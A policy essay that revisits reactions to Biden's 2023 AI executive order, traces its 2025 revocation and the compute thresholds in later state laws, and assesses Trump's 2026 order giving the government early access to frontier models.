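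Mowshowitz replied that this was one way to limit computing power in the future, but not what the order said. Exporters of strong encryption had needed permission, whereas the order only required developers above its threshold to file a report. Still, the comparison became serious when the government considered open-weight models. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy group, urged officials to learn from the encryption debate and leave open models alone, arguing that restrictions would slow innovation without being effective against the risks.

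The history of encryption is also evidence against the idea that rules never shrink. The US government relaxed most of its controls by 2000, after years of lobbying and lawsuits. That should encourage people who want to resist new rules early.

Kevin Fisher, another opponent, called the fight for "code as speech" "dire". He expected people to do more and more of their private thinking in conversation with AI systems, which would let whoever controlled the systems police thought. He wanted a totally free market to prevent this. He also believed that OpenAI and a few others had written the order. Mowshowitz's reading was so different that he found it odd that he and Fisher had read the same document.

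Fisher's legal argument is stronger than his account of the order. American courts have treated source code as protected speech under the First Amendment. According to an article in Lawfare, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a 2024 comment to the government that relied on those cases and warned that courts might find First Amendment problems with export controls on publishing model weights. It is uncertain whether weights deserve the same protection, since nobody reads billions of parameters to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. The argument is much stronger against a ban on publishing models, which Mowshowitz would support, than against a duty to report a training run.

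### What civil-liberties organizations wanted

Mowshowitz quoted no civil-liberties organizations, which matters because most of them wanted more regulation. In August 2023, almost three months before the order, the American Civil Liberties Union asked Vice President Kamala Harris for binding rules on both government and private companies. The ACLU (2023) wanted testing before and after deployment, independent audits, and the withdrawal of systems that could not be made fair. It wanted the same rules to apply to police and intelligence agencies. Its letter cited at least five Black men whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on false facial recognition matches.

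The Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the order as "a new milestone", although its vice president of policy, Samir Jain, told Digiday that an executive order is by definition somewhat limited and that Congress had room to act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) applauded Biden and listed the disclosure of safety tests to the government among the order's provisions, whereas Garzik had seen surveillance in the order.

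Other groups thought the order was too weak. Fight for the Future (2023) doubted that it would make anyone safer, particularly from police use of AI. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2023) called for an immediate moratorium on the most harmful uses and for changes to make it easier for victims to sue. In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to the "huge loopholes" for national security and intelligence agencies. Veena Dubal, writing in the law professors' roundup, wanted some workplace surveillance banned outright. She reported that about 60 percent of large American companies now monitored their workers digitally, up from about 30 percent before the pandemic.

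The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has long defended free speech online, took a position between the two camps in 2025. It asked for transparency when the government buys systems that make decisions about people, and for narrow rules on generative AI.

The organizations and the Twitter critics saw different threats to freedom. The organizations mostly feared what police, employers and spies would do with AI, while Garzik and Fisher feared that the government would control which AI ordinary people could use. These fears are compatible, but section 4.2 is relevant only to the second, and the government learns very little about private citizens from a developer's report about a training run.

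### Slogans, lawsuits and a claim that the order would speed AI up

Accelerationists described the order as a restriction on math. David Johnston wrote that the government had just limited "the amount of Math you are allowed to do", and Marc Andreessen's Twitter profile now read "Techno-optimist. E/acc. Legalize math." The order set no limit, so the slogan is false. It probably caught on because the order's threshold is measured in arithmetic operations.

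Their anger makes more sense given what they expect from AI. In a manifesto published two weeks before the order, Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Mowshowitz thinks racing to superintelligence and giving it to everyone would very probably kill all humans. He gave Andreessen and Doshi some credit, "in a strange way", for focusing on the part of the order that mattered most.

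Doshi pledged at least $100,000 toward any lawsuit to get a court ruling if an agency tried to carry out the order, and asked others to match it. He said the fight was about who would own "the oligopoly of superintelligence", and that nobody should own it. Mowshowitz could not imagine how the suit would work. He pictured Doshi's group suing because someone else had filed a report.

A company that received a demand from the Commerce Department could have brought a more plausible case by arguing that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the demand. Broughel doubted that it did, and Brian Chau, a writer skeptical of AI regulation, asked his lawyer friends much the same question. But the pledge was small for such a case, since it would buy 100 hours of a lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour.

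Agustin Lebron, whom the economist Tyler Cowen quoted on his blog, thought the order would speed up AI development, contrary to what the accelerationists feared. He argued that besides encouraging efficiency, it would embolden OpenAI's competitors, who could build up to the reporting threshold on more equal terms. It would also attract attention and money by showing the world that the US government considered AI capabilities extremely important. Mowshowitz doubted that a reporting rule would change anyone's behavior, which would include the competitors, and he did not think the government's interest would change anyone's mind.

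Mowshowitz preferred an argument from Marcel, a commenter who worked at a federal agency. Marcel said that in every agency, some employees were trying to get approval to use AI while others called it too risky, and that the first group could now say the administration was on their side. Mowshowitz agreed that the order would speed up the government's own use of AI, and he did not mind.

### Crying wolf

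Near the end of the survey, Mowshowitz accused the angriest critics of crying wolf. He asked what they would say about a serious restriction if they reacted this way to a reporting rule. He noted that skeptics often ask people who warn about AI the same kind of question, and he thought it fair to ask it of the critics.

Mowshowitz contrasted them with several calmer people. Jack, the Midjourney employee, called the accelerationist response "totally unhinged" and expected the order to have a negligible effect on the development of new systems. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, pointed out that people already register cars and homes, that officials inspect restaurant kitchens, and that a giant data center is visible from space anyway. Chau considered even a cap on training compute "basically fine".

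Chau was less reassured than this suggests. He said the problem was everything else the Biden administration would use its registry for. Roon's comparison can also support the worry, because a restaurant inspector can close the kitchen. Dave Kasten, who was also calm about the order, compared it to a bartender theatrically rolling up his sleeves before throwing out a troublemaker. Mowshowitz thought the order was at most that, and much slower, but people who see a government preparing to act have good reason to think about what it will do next.

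The charge is fair against Varun and Johnston, who described restrictions that did not exist, but much weaker against people who predicted restrictions, since Mowshowitz predicted them too.

### The case for resisting early

Readers of the survey made the best defense of the accelerationists. One argued that if death by a thousand cuts is plausible, the time to push back is now, not in a few years when the requirements have already grown. Safety advocates likewise argue against waiting until AI systems are dangerous, because by then it may be too late to stop them. A second reader called the accelerationists' horror "commendably wise", given their worldview, because they had seen the first signs of a threat, projected the trend and decided to resist with everything they had. The reader only wished they would apply the same thinking to "a certain other matter".

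A third reader aimed the joke at libertarians, who seemed to believe that "generating a bunch of text" would lead to "bad things happening" when the text was a government report, but not when it came from a language model.

The argument for early resistance is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a regulation might eventually cost the industry $10 billion, and an early campaign would reduce the chance of that by five percentage points more than a late one. Starting early is then worth $500 million, even if the rule costs almost nothing today. Mowshowitz can't dismiss this reasoning without weakening his own case for acting on AI before disaster strikes.

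This argument has two limits. First, the stakes differ because governments can repeal a bad rule, while extinction is permanent. Wolfe (2023) pointed out in *Safety First*, her roundup for Reason, that an executive order is also easier to undo than most rules. Second, the argument supports early opposition but not false claims about the text. The first reader went further, recommending that opponents ignore the "it's just reports" part and turn the order into "a huge political fight". That might work once, but critics who exaggerate the threat from a mild rule will find it harder to persuade people to oppose a harsh one later.

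The journalist Matthew Yglesias wanted to avoid a political fight. He suggested that the press should give the administration's work on AI safety little coverage, because Republicans would oppose it if it became a high-profile issue. A reader of the survey expected the opposite and cited an Ipsos poll in which 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects might put the future of humankind at risk.

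## What does the order's revocation show about the 2023 arguments?

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge to cancel the order, calling it dangerous and accusing Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after the signing, along with 77 other Biden actions.

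Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. It also required agencies to review everything they had done under the Biden order and to suspend or change anything that hindered American dominance in AI.

### What ended and what survived

The revocation mainly ended compulsory reporting by the large labs, as Frazier noted in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025). The Commerce Department never finalized its September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports.

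There was little left to cancel in much of the rest of the order. Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that agencies had already written most of the reports Biden had asked for, and anyone could still use them. The government's AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration created after the order, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before release, according to the think tank CSIS. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on the government's own use of AI, but the new rules kept a chief AI officer in each agency and still required safeguards for high-impact uses.

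The White House said it revoked the order because Biden had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on AI companies, which would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. Thierer, Manne and NetChoice had made much the same argument in 2023. The administration also wanted AI free of "ideological bias", a complaint that hardly appears in Mowshowitz's survey. It did not address the survey's more technical objections, such as Ng's point that small companies would eventually cross a fixed threshold.

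The claim about burdens was weak because Commerce had expected its proposed reports to cost little. The White House had a better case if it meant burdens that might come later, but then it was making the ratchet argument.

Trump didn't cancel everything Biden had done on AI. Frazier noted that Trump left in place Biden's January 2025 order on energy for data centers, perhaps because he wanted the industry to grow. Trump replaced that order with his own in July.

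### A short test of the ratchet

One of Mowshowitz's readers had called it "a guarantee" that the reporting rule would grow into something worse. It didn't, so the guarantee was false. But the order's short life says little about whether such rules usually grow. Suppose that every reporting rule eventually hardens, with a 10 percent chance of doing so in any given year. The chance of seeing nothing happen in 448 days is then

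0.9^(448 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.88.

Even someone who believed in the ratchet should therefore have expected 15 quiet months, so those months lower the odds that the belief is true by only about an eighth.

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI technology that required a license to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2023 order had used the same threshold but required only a report. The department relied on a different law, and the rule did not restrict training a model or publishing its weights. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

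An election stopped the process, so nobody knows what a second Democratic administration would have done with the threshold. People who had urged early resistance could claim some credit, because Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had campaigned against the order, publicly backed Trump in July 2024 and gave technology policy as a reason. But Trump would probably have revoked the order without their help. He had promised to do so seven months before they backed him, and he revoked 77 other actions on the same day as this one.

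### Did publicity turn Republicans against AI safety?

The Mowshowitz reader who disputed Yglesias's warning about publicity expected Republicans to complain that Biden had not gone far enough. Besides the Ipsos poll, this reader cited a Monmouth poll in which 31 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats were "very worried" that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and another 31 percent of each party were somewhat worried.

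Yglesias was right about the party's leaders, at least until 2026, since they pledged to repeal the order and did so. It is less clear that publicity was the cause. Trump promised the repeal so early that he may have opposed the order simply because it was Biden's. The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas also fits the order's sections on discrimination better than its reporting rule. Less press coverage of AI safety would not have hidden those sections, because the White House itself was advertising them.

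The reader was wrong about the politicians but partly right about voters. When Republican leaders tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. In June 2026 CSIS said that Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI even if that slowed innovation, and that opposition to data centers had become a rare point of agreement between the parties. That month the Republican senator Ted Cruz called on Congress to address catastrophic risk, though he attached the usual conditions about China and free expression.

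Neither of them predicted that one AI model would change the administration's position more than three years of argument had.

### The threshold in state law

One reader of *Reactions to the Executive Order* had expected the order's vocabulary to matter more than its requirements. The revocation was a good test of this prediction because it removed the requirements, but legislators could still use the order's definitions.

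The prediction has held up well. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, uses the same number and adds a minimum training cost of $100 million. Both states also require large developers to publish or keep written safety plans and report serious incidents, which goes further than Biden's order did.

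State Senator Scott Wiener used the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that he introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed. Biden's order probably explains why American legislators chose 10^26, but they might have used some compute threshold even without the order. The European Union put a threshold of 10^25 in its AI Act only a few weeks after the order.

California's SB 53 also helps with Ng's worry about small companies, because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup could cross the compute threshold without taking on those duties. With a similar revenue condition, a legislature could lower the threshold without burdening small companies. It may need to lower it, because by Kaplan's figures most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not count as frontier models under the California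 definition. From 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

The federal government may still override these laws. Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill would temporarily block some state laws (law firm Pillsbury, 2026).

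### Trump's order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave only selected partners access to it. Officials and banks rushed to get access, and the White House began to consider rules it had rejected.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives attending, but he withdrew it at the last minute after some of them objected. He signed a similar version on 2 June. The one notable change CSIS found from a leaked draft was that the government would get early access to new models for up to 30 days instead of 90.

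The main provisions are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the official text of the order. They differ from Biden's reporting rule in almost every respect:

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Trump's order, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, a public number | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
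| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides what is covered | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |

The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", and that sharing may happen well before the public release. Officials can also help choose those partners. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

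Lawyers and journalists disagreed about how large a step Trump's order was. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* said it went further than Biden's order, because Biden had never encouraged developers to hand over the models themselves. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that Trump's order did not require companies to share anything. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

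### Is it voluntary?

Mowshowitz thought the order in effect created a licensing system. A lab could refuse to take part, but he expected the government to make things difficult for any lab that refused. He dismissed the clause ruling out licenses as meaningless.

He also thought the order was easier to abuse than the Biden order's frontier provisions. Officials could delay a release beyond 30 days, demand concessions or decide which companies got a model first. They might also keep a model from outside testers such as METR or Britain's AI Security Institute for a month. He disliked giving the central role to spies and wanted CAISI to run the tests. Even so, he preferred the order to nothing, which he thought was the alternative, and he wanted Congress to turn it into a proper law soon.

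Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the order a small-to-medium mistake. He saw it as preparation for licensing. He thought classifying the details was egregious because most employees at AI labs have no security clearance, so researchers might not know whether the government's threshold covered the model they were training. He also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Ball suspected that officials wanted secrecy because they could not agree on a better threshold than 10^26 operations.

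While the order still looked dead, Ball had agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent safety advocate, that its system was probably worse than nothing. This counts against Mowshowitz's view that anyone worried about AI should accept it. A bad system can make a good one harder to pass, especially if it gives intelligence agencies a role they will want to keep.

Mowshowitz and Ball saw the order as a victory for the officials who worried about safety and a defeat for David Sacks. CSIS concluded that accelerationists "still rule the roost", because the major labs were already letting CAISI test their models and the order mostly extended this testing to more agencies. CSIS and Mowshowitz disagreed partly because CSIS was comparing the order with the licensing system that some officials had suggested that spring, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with the complete inaction that had seemed likely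 a week earlier.

Mowshowitz's claim that participation is mandatory in practice is plausible, particularly for a lab that sells to the government. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates". But calling this "licensing" goes too far, because a licensing agency can refuse a license and this order gives nobody the power to block a release. The better test would be what happens when a lab declines to take part or releases a model against the government's wishes.

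### Who kept to their principles?

Mowshowitz told his readers to watch who applied the same standards to this order as to earlier ones. Samuel Hammond did well by that test, since he supported narrow oversight of frontier labs under both presidents. He had welcomed Biden's compute threshold, and in 2026 he was glad that Trump's order existed and worried less than Ball that it would become a licensing system. But he wanted a civilian agency to do the work and publish its methods, and he feared that having a spy agency review models would make foreigners trust the models less.

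Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission who is usually skeptical of regulation, also judged Trump's order by its text. He approved of the shorter review and the clause against licensing. He objected that officials could pick winners because they had no deadline for deciding whether a model was covered or for giving their views on who should receive it next. Yet he thought the order might improve on the informal arrangements already in place. His response passes the test Mowshowitz set for predictable critics in 2023, because he identified which parts he would keep and which he would fix.

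Sacks did worse. He helped delay the order, then defended it once the window shrank to 30 days. He granted that it could grow into something like drug approval, but said the text forbade this and Trump would not allow it. Mowshowitz thought this was hypocritical, since Sacks and his allies had rejected the same kind of reassurance about other people's proposals. We also can't infer from Trump's intentions what a president will do with the system after 2029.

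In 2023 Mowshowitz told critics to read what Biden's order said and treated a harmful expansion of it as unlikely. Sacks said almost the same about Trump's order, but this time Mowshowitz looked past the text. He had some justification, because Trump's order gave officials more discretion. Companies could check for themselves whether they had passed Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold in Trump's order is classified. Still, Mowshowitz's reading relies on what officials might do with informal power, which was Thierer's main argument in 2023.

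Brad Smith of Microsoft was consistent in his own way. Having praised Biden's order, he called Trump's "an important step".

### The framework and the September accord

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, as the order had said they would be. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the framework itself was unclassified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

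This secrecy supports Ball's objection more than any other. The public could read and debate the Biden order's threshold, as hundreds of people did within two days, but it can't debate a document that only the government and the largest labs have seen. Small developers therefore have more reason to suspect regulatory capture than they did in 2023.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a separate safety accord. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord created no new legal requirements,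 though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

### An order from 2026

In 2023 Mowshowitz joked that some critics seemed to be reading an order that had traveled back in time "from a possible 2026". The actual 2026 order has a few of the features those critics described. Officials can now help choose which companies receive the most capable models first, much as Garzik feared, and the voluntary review could become the back-door regulation that Thierer warned about.

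But the critics were wrong about how this would happen. They expected officials to build on Biden's reporting rule. Instead, a president who disliked regulation revoked it, and 16 months later signed something more intrusive because a new model could break into computers. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in the 1980s that governments grow mainly during crises and never shrink all the way back. His version of the ratchet fits these events much better. It also gives opponents of regulation less reason to fight early reporting rules, since a crisis can produce new controls with or without them.

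The fight may even have left them worse off. If Biden's rule had survived, and if training Mythos took more than 10^26 operations, as Nesov thought possible, Anthropic would have had to report on the model during training. A civilian department would then have had some time to prepare under public rules, although officials may have had much the same warning through Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI.
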